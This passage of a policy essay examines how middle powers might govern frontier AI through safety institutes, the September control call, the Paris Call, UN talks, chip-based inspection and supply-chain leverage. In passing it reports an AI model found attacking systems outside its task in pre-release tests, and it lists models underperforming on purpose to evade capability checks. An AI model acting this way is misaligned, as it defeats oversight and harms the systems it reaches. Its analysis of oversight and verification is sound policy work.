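Joining the Network does not give an institute the right to test unreleased models. AISI was the only member outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026. The Network's joint exercises have relied heavily on open-weight models.

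An institute with early access may also be unable to tell the others what it found. Developers can make confidentiality a condition of sharing a model, and a tester that broke it would probably not receive the next model. AISI could then know of a serious flaw before release and not be allowed to warn Kenya. A better agreement would let the tester send other governments a short warning without the technical details.

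Some results are dangerous to publish even if the developer agrees. In a paper that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute favours openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold biological, chemical and cyber datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. This is sensible because attackers also read these papers, but it makes the findings most relevant to a catastrophe the least likely to reach a government through public reports. Britain could share them privately with Australia and Canada through the Five Eyes alliance. Kenya and Singapore, which belong to the Network but not to the alliance, would need another arrangement.

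### Who sets the agenda

Most governments aren't in the Network. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that richer countries write the rules and invite others to sign them afterwards. They use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They note that Britain, South Korea and France hosted the main AI summits up to 2025. They also examine the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Peru and four other Latin American states helped to negotiate it, but by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed. Schwab and colleagues add that no African state took part in the negotiations. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the treaty's committee only in 2025, after the text had opened for signature.

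This evidence shows who attended and who signed, which is not quite the same as who had influence. Peru attended but did not sign, and Okolo and Raji do not explain why. Their chapter is also about AI governance in general, where poorer countries' priorities often differ from those of the safety institutes. They describe the African Union's 2024 strategy as covering four kinds of risk: environmental damage, faults such as bias and poor data protection, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. None of these concerns weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

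More seats for African governments could therefore shift attention away from catastrophic risk. But leaving them out doesn't help manage that risk either. A ministry with five technical staff is unlikely to lend one to a network that ignores its most urgent problems. Some tests, such as Kenya's fraud tasks, are useful for both those problems and catastrophic risk, because an agent that refuses to write phishing messages may also be harder for a more ambitious attacker to use.

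Some efforts to correct the imbalance have begun. Rwanda hosted an African summit in April 2025 that drew more than 2,000 delegates, and 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed its declaration on AI. The $60 billion fund meant to support the declaration is still only a proposal. Okolo and Raji also mention AI Safety Asia, which trains civil servants. They recommend more training of this kind, money for travel to meetings, rotating leadership of international bodies, and regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta.

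The UN panel has opened its membership more widely than the Network, with an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Even so, it has only 40 seats, so at least 153 of the 193 member states have no national on the panel. Regional centres would let more officials do the work themselves. Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador, for example, all have Quechua speakers and could share the cost of testing models in that language.

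Some rich countries also work with their neighbours on AI safety. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), Norway will make the safety of the most advanced models its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital policy cooperation in 2027. Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced the plan in Copenhagen on 6 November 2026, after Norway's prime minister and Finland's president appealed in September for human control of frontier AI. At the same meeting, Nordic and Baltic ministers agreed that the region had become too dependent on a few providers of critical digital services, and pointed to closer cooperation on cloud connections and undersea cables.

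The announcement sets a priority but does not mention a budget, a joint institute or a programme of tests. Norway and Iceland have a particular reason to want one. The six other countries in the group belong to the European Union and so have at least an indirect place in the Network, while these two have none. Canada's institute costs about US$7 million a year. Split equally among the eight Nordic and Baltic countries, the same budget would come to

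$7 million / 8 ≈ $0.9 million each

That could pay for tests of whether safeguards hold in Icelandic or Latvian.

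## Joint diplomacy and bargaining power

Norway has also looked for partners far outside its region. On 21 September 2026 its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal for mandatory tests of frontier models and, possibly, a new international institution. Støre recruited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as a signatory by text message. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Carney agreed within ten minutes.

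A leader can sign an agreement quickly because signing requires almost no sacrifice. Changing what OpenAI or the US or Chinese government does will be harder, and it depends on what the signatories can offer or withhold.

### What the September call asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

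The wording is weaker than it looks. A company can always change its own policy, so the request for mandatory testing needs a law. UN members could satisfy the request made to them by holding a few meetings.

The call does not specify which capabilities matter, what level would count as a threshold, who would measure it or what the institution would verify. It also mentions no penalties. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

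The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the gaps matter. AISI's early tests found the model attacking systems outside its task, and OpenAI later released it with safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it complied with the call, because an independent evaluator had access before release and the call doesn't specify which result should stop a release.

Vague wording helped the organisers get Germany, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates to sign the same text within days. Some of them would probably not have signed if it had included a compute limit or a schedule of fines.

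### Who signed, and the case of France

The first version has 22 signatures. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives the count as 22 leaders from 20 countries, which includes Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed:

20 countries + 1 extra Finnish signature + 1 for the Commission = 22

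Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because Finland appears twice. No Latin American leader signed. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign either, according to *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

The call remains open to new signatures, but the published list of 22 does not include French President Emmanuel Macron. He was discussing AI regulation with Carney while Støre was recruiting, and on 9 November he launched his own declaration. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, so France has endorsed the effort.

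Six countries signed the Paris Call at its launch: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had signed in September. The important addition was ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, which promised outside testing and ways to shut their models down. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

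Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The number of supporters is growing faster than the obligations. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers' evaluations should cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public register, but the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

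### Responses at the UN and beyond

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September call the day it appeared. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that he also urged outside experts, including those at frontier developers and AI safety institutes, to work with the UN's scientific panel.

A few days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that it should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, like the one on climate change. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and a forum for negotiation, and negotiate specific limits later. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and its first binding emission targets took effect in 2005. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in months, so a thirteen-year wait for binding limits on AI would be far too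 long.

On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown that the UN held with Barbados, Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports the deadline). The framework would include common approaches to testing, minimum transparency and independent oversight of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

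This is only a request to begin talks, but it is the closest thing to a UN follow-up so far. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* notes that the summit produced no treaty or firm funding, and that there is no sign of commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office in December, so his successor will have to maintain the deadline.

The American government has rejected the whole approach. Donald Trump told the UN that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also quotes Trump as saying that he avoids deeper cooperation with China because the leader in a race doesn't open up to its rival. He still agreed with Xi Jinping to set up a line for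 reporting dangerous incidents. Washington will evidently cooperate a little with a country that could harm it or catch up with it, which is a discouraging precedent for Finland.

China did not sign the September call either, but its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a consensus-based global framework to be set up soon. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that Beijing has no reason to accept a ceiling while its models are catching up and its electricity supply is growing. It also notes that China founded its own intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July. China gives up little by supporting UN talks as long as nobody proposes a limit on Chinese models.

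Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, told journalists that politicians had lost control of companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years. According to cash.ch, he said Brussels and Washington should instead enforce existing EU law and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

He is right about the speed. Von der Leyen signed a call for future oversight when her own Commission already had enforcement powers under the AI Act. Both of his remedies have limits. Hacking law usually requires intent, which was missing in the Medicare breach, and EU law can't stop a model from running outside the EU. But the Commission could use its powers now while negotiating a treaty.

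### What inspectors would count

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to A News. The agency's inspectors verify that states have not diverted nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. They weigh and sample the material, seal containers, review camera footage and check the books:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

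The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a state to make one bomb, so inspectors know what to look for and how large an error matters.

The best equivalent in AI is the chip. A chip is a physical object with a serial number, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, as assumed earlier for Mistral's cluster, a developer that wants to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs

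10^26 / (10^15 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 13,000 chips

An inspector could treat 13,000 such chips as the counterpart of the 8 kilograms. But if the world has 10 million of them and the inspectors' count is off by 1 percent, the 100,000 missing chips would be enough for seven such runs at once.

Inspectors who found the chips would also need the operator's logs, and some way to check them, to learn how the chips were being used. The same cluster can run a model for hospitals in the morning and train a new one at night.

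| What inspectors check | How they could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Match serial numbers with factory and sales records | Smuggled chips, and the use of declared ones |
| Training runs | Compare computing logs with electricity use | Runs in undeclared sites, or false logs |
| Capabilities | Run agreed tests with safeguards off | Models that underperform on purpose, or that improve with better software |
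| Incidents | Search developers' records of agents' actions | Anything the developer did not record |

The September call refers to capability thresholds, which are the hardest to measure. A rule might, for example, require states to meet once a model could finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, in at least half of its attempts. AISI's ten attempts with each version of Mythos Preview would not have settled whether either version met this threshold, because the plausible range for each one's success rate includes 50 percent. The developer would dispute the result, and governments would need rules on the number of attempts, the amount of text the model may process and who pays for the tests.

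A compute threshold is easier to check but goes out of date, because better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. Once a model exists, anyone with access to its weights can also copy them, and inspectors can't seal every copy.

Modelling an AI agency on the IAEA would also create a political problem. The IAEA fully inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency that worked the same way would thoroughly inspect countries without frontier developers, such as Norway, while the United States would choose which of its sites to open.

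The IAEA cannot punish violators. When it finds a serious breach, its board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements, but the governments that received the warning did not stop the country from testing a bomb in 2006.

### Where bargaining power comes from

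Since the US government will not join voluntarily, the signatories need something that it or US companies want. The signatories and their possible partners have five main sources of bargaining power.

| Source | Main holders | Threat or offer | Cost to the holder | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment and components | Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Withhold machines, materials or memory chips, or attach conditions to their sale | Lost sales, and customers who look for other suppliers | American controls on parts, Chinese controls on minerals |
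| Energy and data-centre sites | United Arab Emirates, Norway, Canada, Iceland | Offer land and power in return for inspections | Lost investment | Refusal of chip export licences, relocation |
| Markets | European Union, Japan, India, Brazil | Make safety duties a condition of sale | Loss of useful services | Tariffs, withdrawal of models |
| Skilled people | Britain, Canada, France, India | Recruit researchers and fund safety work | Salaries and computing | Higher pay offers from developers |
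| Diplomatic neutrality | Switzerland, Singapore, Norway | Host talks, inspectors or emergency channels | Less freedom to take sides | Exclusion from talks |

Only two of the five holders of chipmaking equipment and components, the Netherlands and Germany, signed in September. A supplier that uses its position as leverage can drive customers away. In 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The Korean companies kept their factories running, found other suppliers and developed substitutes at home, and Japanese exporters lost business. Customers can replace a chemical in a year or two, but replacing a lithography machine takes much longer.

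Energy gives a government the most influence before construction, when a developer is choosing between countries. After a company builds a mine, the host can raise its demands because the company can't move the mine. A data centre gives the host less of that advantage, because the company can shift its computing to another site over the network and the chips lose much of their value within a few years. The United Arab Emirates also depends on American export licences for the chips in a campus that American companies plan to build in Abu Dhabi, which could eventually use 5 gigawatts. If the Emirates demanded the logs of every training run there, Washington could stop approving the chips.

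Markets are the source that most governments share. Macron argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a country, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Mottley wants the right to shut off any model that Barbados buys, as a condition of the purchase. Barbados alone would not frighten a developer, but small markets can add up. Take the earlier example of a country where a developer expects $30 million in profit and would rather leave than pay $40 million for a safety measure. If the measure changes the model itself, the developer pays for it only once, however many countries require it. Three such countries acting together change the sum:

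3 × $30 million = $90 million lost by leaving, against $40 million to comply

Complying is now the better option for the developer. This is the strongest economic argument for a coalition, but it applies only to measures that the developer can't cheaply limit to one country, such as filtering the training data.

Retaliation would probably come from the American government. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The government could also cut off access to models, as it did in June 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute fed European distrust of American dominance in AI.

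Governments have less control over skilled people. A democracy can't forbid its scientists to move to San Francisco, but it can offer them a reason to stay or return. The United States has made this easier. In September 2025 it put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use, and the order against Anthropic cut off even the company's own foreign staff. A few dozen recruits could transform a small safety institute but would hardly slow a frontier developer with thousands of employees.

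Neutral countries can provide a place for rivals to meet, technical staff whom both sides accept, and perhaps inspectors. They can't threaten to withdraw this help to get what they want, since a mediator that makes demands soon stops being neutral. Norway has mediated in several conflicts, but it now leads a campaign that the United States opposes. The United States and China also set up their incident line without a mediator, so they may have limited use for one until they need to verify each other's promises.

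### The Dutch position in lithography

The Dutch company ASML is the chip industry's most famous bottleneck. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In these machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma, which emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Extremely smooth mirrors direct the light onto the silicon, because glass would absorb it.

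Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser, both in Germany. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that is ASML's most important American supplier. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, but Cymer's factory, engineers and exports remain subject to American law.

The Dutch government has used its control over lithography exports before. In 2019 it let a licence for an EUV shipment to China lapse, and in 2023 it began to require export licences for some older immersion machines. Both decisions followed American pressure, and the government has never used this control against American wishes.

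Suppose the government announced that it would license new EUV machines only for chipmakers that register every AI chip they make and open the register to international inspectors. Inspectors would then have the records they need to count chips, and the condition would be more moderate than an embargo.

The demand would first reach ASML's customers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the United States. OpenAI uses chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC manufactures and doesn't buy lithography machines itself, so the demand would affect it only if both companies and Taiwan's government, which depends on American protection, passed it on.

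It would also act slowly, because the machines already in the factories would keep printing. Take round numbers of 300 machines in use and 50 new ones a year. If every new delivery stopped, the shortfall compared with normal growth would be

50 / 350 ≈ 14% after one year

100 / 400 = 25% after two years

Prices would rise well before that, since chipmakers plan years ahead. But a developer that already has its chips could keep training, and two years is a long time in this industry. ASML could increase the pressure by withholding spare parts and maintenance, without which the machines gradually break down. That would be a much more hostile act, and it would disrupt the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment as well as AI.

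Washington could respond faster by stopping Cymer from sending light sources or technical data to Veldhoven. ASML could not finish new EUV machines without them. American export rules also cover some foreign-made machines that contain controlled American parts or depend on American technology, so the United States could try to control who receives machines that ASML had already built. It could also add tariffs on Dutch goods. ASML earned about €8 billion from EUV machines in 2024, out of total sales of about €28 billion, and much of that would be at risk.

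This retaliation would hurt the United States too, since American AI companies need the chips. Either country can stop production, but not without harming itself. The side that cares more about the issue may win such a dispute, but the Netherlands also relies on American security guarantees and software. A Dutch prime minister would have to believe that a catastrophe was close before taking the risk.

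China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports of the cheap, simple chips that Nexperia finishes there. Carmakers warned that they would run out, and the Dutch minister suspended his order less than two months after issuing it.

The Netherlands would have more bargaining power if other countries joined it. Germany could agree to withhold mirrors and lasers from any attempt to build EUV machines elsewhere, and Japan could stop its own equipment makers from filling gaps in supply. Even with their support, the Netherlands would be more likely to secure a register of chips by offering it to Washington than by issuing an ultimatum, because American officials already want to know which chips reach China.

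### A treaty that could start without the great powers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement meant to solve this problem by combining many countries' bargaining power. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. The paper assumes that neither the United States nor China will join at first.

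Members would accept limits on their own AI research and let others verify them. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed an agreed red line, members would impose penalties fixed in advance, starting with tighter export controls and escalating to sanctions and then complete economic isolation. They would act simultaneously so that a superpower would have to spread its retaliation across the whole group. In the most extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI development like an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

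For verification, the proposal relies on a separate draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. That treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Owners of more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared, monitored facilities. Inspectors would also monitor chip production.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Below that level, they could sign without having to confront anyone. The 20 countries in the September call are a useful test. In 2024 they produced roughly $17 trillion of the world's $111 trillion and had about 490 million of its 8.1 billion people:

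17 / 111 ≈ 15% of output

0.49 / 8.1 ≈ 6% of population

Adding France and Britain would raise the group's share of output to about 21 percent, but its share of population to only 8 percent. India alone could then close the population gap. Without India, the group would need several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil, most of which have shown more interest in gaining access to AI than in limiting it.

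The limits would also hurt some members. By the earlier estimate, Mistral Large 4 took about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, nine times the proposed maximum. France would have to forbid its leading AI company from repeating that training run while American and Chinese rivals carried on. Macron wants binding conditions for market access, but nothing suggests that he wants to restrict Mistral in this way.

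The self-defence clause is the least credible part. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The most likely targets also have nuclear weapons. A coalition could drop the clause and keep the trade measures, and would probably attract more members by doing so.

### Defection and absence

Each member of a coalition benefits from the pressure the others apply but bears the burden of applying its own. A government can therefore gain by signing a joint agreement and not enforcing it, as long as the other members do. Washington can encourage this by offering one member early access to a new model or tariff relief.

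Canada has already given way quickly to US trade pressure. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Carney, who was already prime minister, has since signed both the September call and the Paris Call. He may fully support both, but three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, which leaves his government exposed to the same pressure.

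In the example of the three small markets, the developer still complies after one defection because it has $60 million to lose. After two defections, it has only $30 million to lose, which is less than the $40 million cost of the safety measure, so complying is no longer worthwhile. A coalition should therefore recruit more members than it needs. Automatic penalties would also help, though any parliament can vote to leave a treaty.

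Past treaties give mixed evidence on whether a group of countries can succeed without the most important ones. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricted trade with non-members, as the middle-power proposal would, and almost every country joined. But the United States, the largest producer, supported it from the start. The 1997 treaty against landmines worked fairly well without the United States, China or Russia, because each member could destroy its own mines and the stigma against mines also affected countries that had not joined.

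The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 after 50 states ratified it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and it has not eliminated any warheads. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be similarly ineffective if its members could offer only their own restraint. The members' chipmaking equipment and large markets give them more influence than that, if they are willing to use it.

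If only one of the two powers stays out, the coalition faces a different problem. Restricting only the chips that American companies use would help Chinese developers catch up, and Washington would treat it as a hostile act. Acting only against China, which already can't buy EUV machines, would carry out existing American policy and add little safety. Equal limits on both are easier to defend, but Brussels, Ottawa and The Hague would face retaliation from both.

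Britain could bring the United States and China into the talks when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Chatham House noted Britain's absence from the September call, but Andy Burnham has promised to lead work on a global agreement. The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could weaken any text until it contains only what both already accept. That might still include sharing incident reports, which the two governments have agreed to exchange with each other and could also share with countries such as Australia or Peru.

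## The debate over what these governments should prioritise

No government outside the United States and China has enough money, staff or goodwill in Washington to pursue all of these policies at once. For example, a diplomat who demands mandatory tests at a meeting may leave without the model access that the country's cyber agency needed. Advisers therefore disagree about what should come first, and most favour one of four priorities.

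| Priority | Premise | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Influence frontier development from outside | The worst harms start with the developer, and foreign governments can change what it does | The US government can shield its companies and punish the countries that try |
| Secure dependable access to foreign models | A country with weaker AI than its attackers and competitors will lose to them | The supplier can still cut the country off, after the country has come to depend on it |
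| Build a joint frontier model | No foreign supplier is reliable enough | It costs a fortune, needs American chips and adds another developer to the race |
| Deploy AI safely and build resilience at home | A government can protect its own systems but can't control foreign models | Backups and vaccines can't reverse a lasting loss of human control |

Norway's prime minister and Finland's president publicly back the first priority. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues for a joint model, and Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues for safe deployment. Anton Leicht prefers access, wants far more work on resilience, and has estimated the cost of a joint model in case access fails. He rejects only the attempt to influence development from outside.

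### Leicht's case against outside pressure

Leicht thinks the AI safety movement, the campaigners and researchers who worry most about catastrophic risk, treats other countries mainly as a way to change what happens in the United States and China. He thinks this doesn't work.

Leicht's main reason is that foreign rules succeed when few people are watching. Mid-level officials agree on the details, companies build their compliance systems, and by the time politicians object, the rules are hard to remove. He thinks the EU's data protection law succeeded in roughly this way. AI rules now attract attention from the start, because governments see AI as central to their economies and security, and Washington watches any foreign rule that affects American companies. Leicht doesn't expect a Democratic president to welcome European regulation either. He also doubts that the EU's code of practice adds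 enough transparency beyond what California's law requires to justify the effort that went into it.

He is harsher about treaties. He thinks most of the powerful people who make decisions about AI haven't heard of the call for international "red lines" that campaigners took to the UN. The campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI propose isolating countries that cross a red line, and he credits them with being honest about how much pressure would be necessary. But he thinks no group of governments would accept the plan, since a member couldn't back out safely and each could gain a lot by defecting.

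Leicht also argues that trying to constrain the United States through foreign law does damage. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European imports, and when campaigners announce this aim, Washington becomes more suspicious of modest agreements too. A middle power that uses its limited bargaining power to slow down OpenAI has less left for trade, defence or access to models. Ministers then stop listening to the people who proposed this, even when those people have good advice about cyber defence.

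The argument about cost is stronger than the argument that influence is impossible. Britain regained early access to test models in October 2026 after lobbying the White House, so a foreign government can sometimes change an American decision. But that decision was about who could see a model, and there is no comparable case of a foreign government changing how an American company trained one.

### Replies from those who favour a coalition

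Some supporters of a coalition agree with Leicht that Canada has little influence over AI development on its own. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, days after the American export-control order. One policy adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser concluded that Canada needed partners, whereas Leicht concludes that it needs a different goal.

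Another speaker, just back from California, said that people working on frontier models at several American companies wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate" because they didn't trust their own government to act in good faith. The meeting's rules kept the speaker anonymous, so nobody can check how many employees think this. Yoshua Bengio, speaking on the record, argued that countries can't get the full benefits of AI without safety, which would mean that safety work serves the national interest instead of competing with it.

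Supporters can also point to a case in which the American president backed down. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* recounts how Donald Trump threatened to invade Greenland and impose heavy tariffs on countries that opposed him. European leaders stood by Denmark and prepared their own trade measures, financial markets reacted badly, and Trump settled for a security pact. The threat of American retaliation therefore does not always decide the outcome. But European governments could easily see what they would lose if a neighbour lost territory, while a dangerous training run in California is much harder to see.

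The same article calls the response to Mark Carney's January appeal for middle-power unity "distinctly patchy". Brazil, India and South Africa are unsure why Canada should lead. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports that Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued in July that middle powers have no coherent basis for alignment. He may be right, but the US government also benefits if middle powers believe this.

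The two sides are closer than they sound. Leicht accepts that a strong group of middle powers might one day influence AI development if its members first build strength by pursuing their own interests. Supporters of a coalition would answer that this could take too long, especially if the danger is a loss of control.

### Resilience and deployment at home

Leicht expects AI-assisted crime to affect middle powers early and severely, because their people are wealthy enough to be attractive targets and their governments are slow to adopt defences. He also sees an opportunity in these governments' limited power to regulate AI models. American officials who become worried about misuse may regulate the models, but European officials would have to pay for defences instead, which other countries could also use. Europe and parts of East Asia are already rearming, so advocates of cyber and biological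 defence could seek funding from rearmament budgets.

He also thinks that helping countries such as South Korea or the Netherlands adapt their economies to AI makes the world safer. If AI moves wages and profits to a few American companies, the US government can tax those companies and support its own people, but most other governments can't. A government that believes its country is ruined might take desperate measures, such as starting a war or using its place in the chip supply chain to try to stop AI development.

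Safe deployment and resilience can conflict, though such plans usually include both. Wired-Gov's article recommends using AI for specific tasks in farming, shipbuilding and healthcare, with attention to safety from the start. This could make a health service better and cheaper, but it would also leave the service more vulnerable if the model failed or its supplier withdrew it, unless staff could still do the work without it. Keeping those staff would reduce the savings, so a finance minister who approved the project to save money may not want to pay for them.

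### What dependable access would require

The security argument for access is that attackers will get strong models whatever a government does. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects them to steal models, bypass safeguards or use open-weight models that are nearly as good as the best. He distinguishes three supply risks because a remedy for one may not work against another.

A supplier might raise its prices or quietly offer a weaker product. A government can limit this risk by designing its systems so that it can switch models. A supplier might also ration computing power to keep more for its own training or for customers in its own country. This is harder to guard against because a government can't stockpile AI capability as it can oil, but it can spread its contracts across data centres in several places.

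Finally, a supplier might cut the country off. Leicht thinks no country can afford complete protection against this. He suggests keeping secure data centres, with suitable contracts, for national security work, and a second-tier developer such as Mistral as a fallback. He calls a complete cut-off the "nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility. The United States nevertheless imposed one in June 2026. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that American officials were thinking about domestic cyber security and didn't seriously consider the effect on allies. If so, good behaviour offers allies limited protection against losing access.

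In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole strategy. She argues that tying European industry to American frontier developers is "a recipe for further capture", and mocks the premise that frontier models will be the source of all value. Her objection is strongest if second-tier models are good enough for most factories and offices. It is weaker for cyber defence, where a small difference in capability between the attacker's and defender's models can decide who wins.

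Access may also come with political conditions. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). The State Department has said that a country can't be a trusted partner in it while seriously taking part in initiatives that promote a "competing vision", according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The obvious target is China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but a draft letter described by Brookings doesn't mention China, and its wording could also cover independent projects by American allies. A government might then have to choose between better access and a joint effort to regulate the companies that provide it.

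### A frontier model for $500 billion

The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to the Oxford Martin School. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that allied democracies would need a single company to stop depending on American developers. Governments would mostly fund and largely own the company but would not run it. It would absorb teams from firms such as Mistral and Cohere, hire researchers from American laboratories, and deal with each government through a senior official appointed for the purpose.

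| Item over four years | Cost in $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Compensation to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing companies or parts of them | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign coding agents | 3 |
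| **Total** | **486–511** |

Leicht stresses that these are guesses, and his $3 billion allowance for electricity looks low. The data centres would need 5 to 6 gigawatts. Running 5 gigawatts for a year takes about 44 million megawatt-hours, which would use up the whole allowance at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour. But an error of several billion dollars would hardly change the total. He seems most candid about the second-largest item, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes".

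He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders. Together they produce roughly $23 trillion a year, so the burden would be

$500 billion / (4 × $23 trillion) ≈ 0.5% of output a year

These governments could afford the venture, but in an interview by Reed (2026), recorded in June, Leicht said that no treasury would agree to pay its share of a speculative project with no clear customers. He expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, reaching $600 billion by December 2026.

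The project would also need American help to begin. Nvidia would have to sell it chips, and the project's engineers would want American coding agents, which already do much of the work in frontier laboratories. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would withhold chipmaking equipment if Washington blocked the sale of chips. Allowing the sale would be a smaller concession for Washington than slowing down, and Nvidia would have its own reasons to lobby for the project. But Washington could also draw one member away with a generous private deal. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, and he would make members commit most of the money in advance with no way to get it back.

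He concludes that none of this will happen. Replying in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj praises the essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing. Brookings proposes a more modest plan in which middle powers share some large training runs, computing and testing while still buying from American companies. The plan would focus on industrial AI and critical infrastructure, where customers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. It would still cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings admits that the most plausible funding sources would provide only tens of billions.

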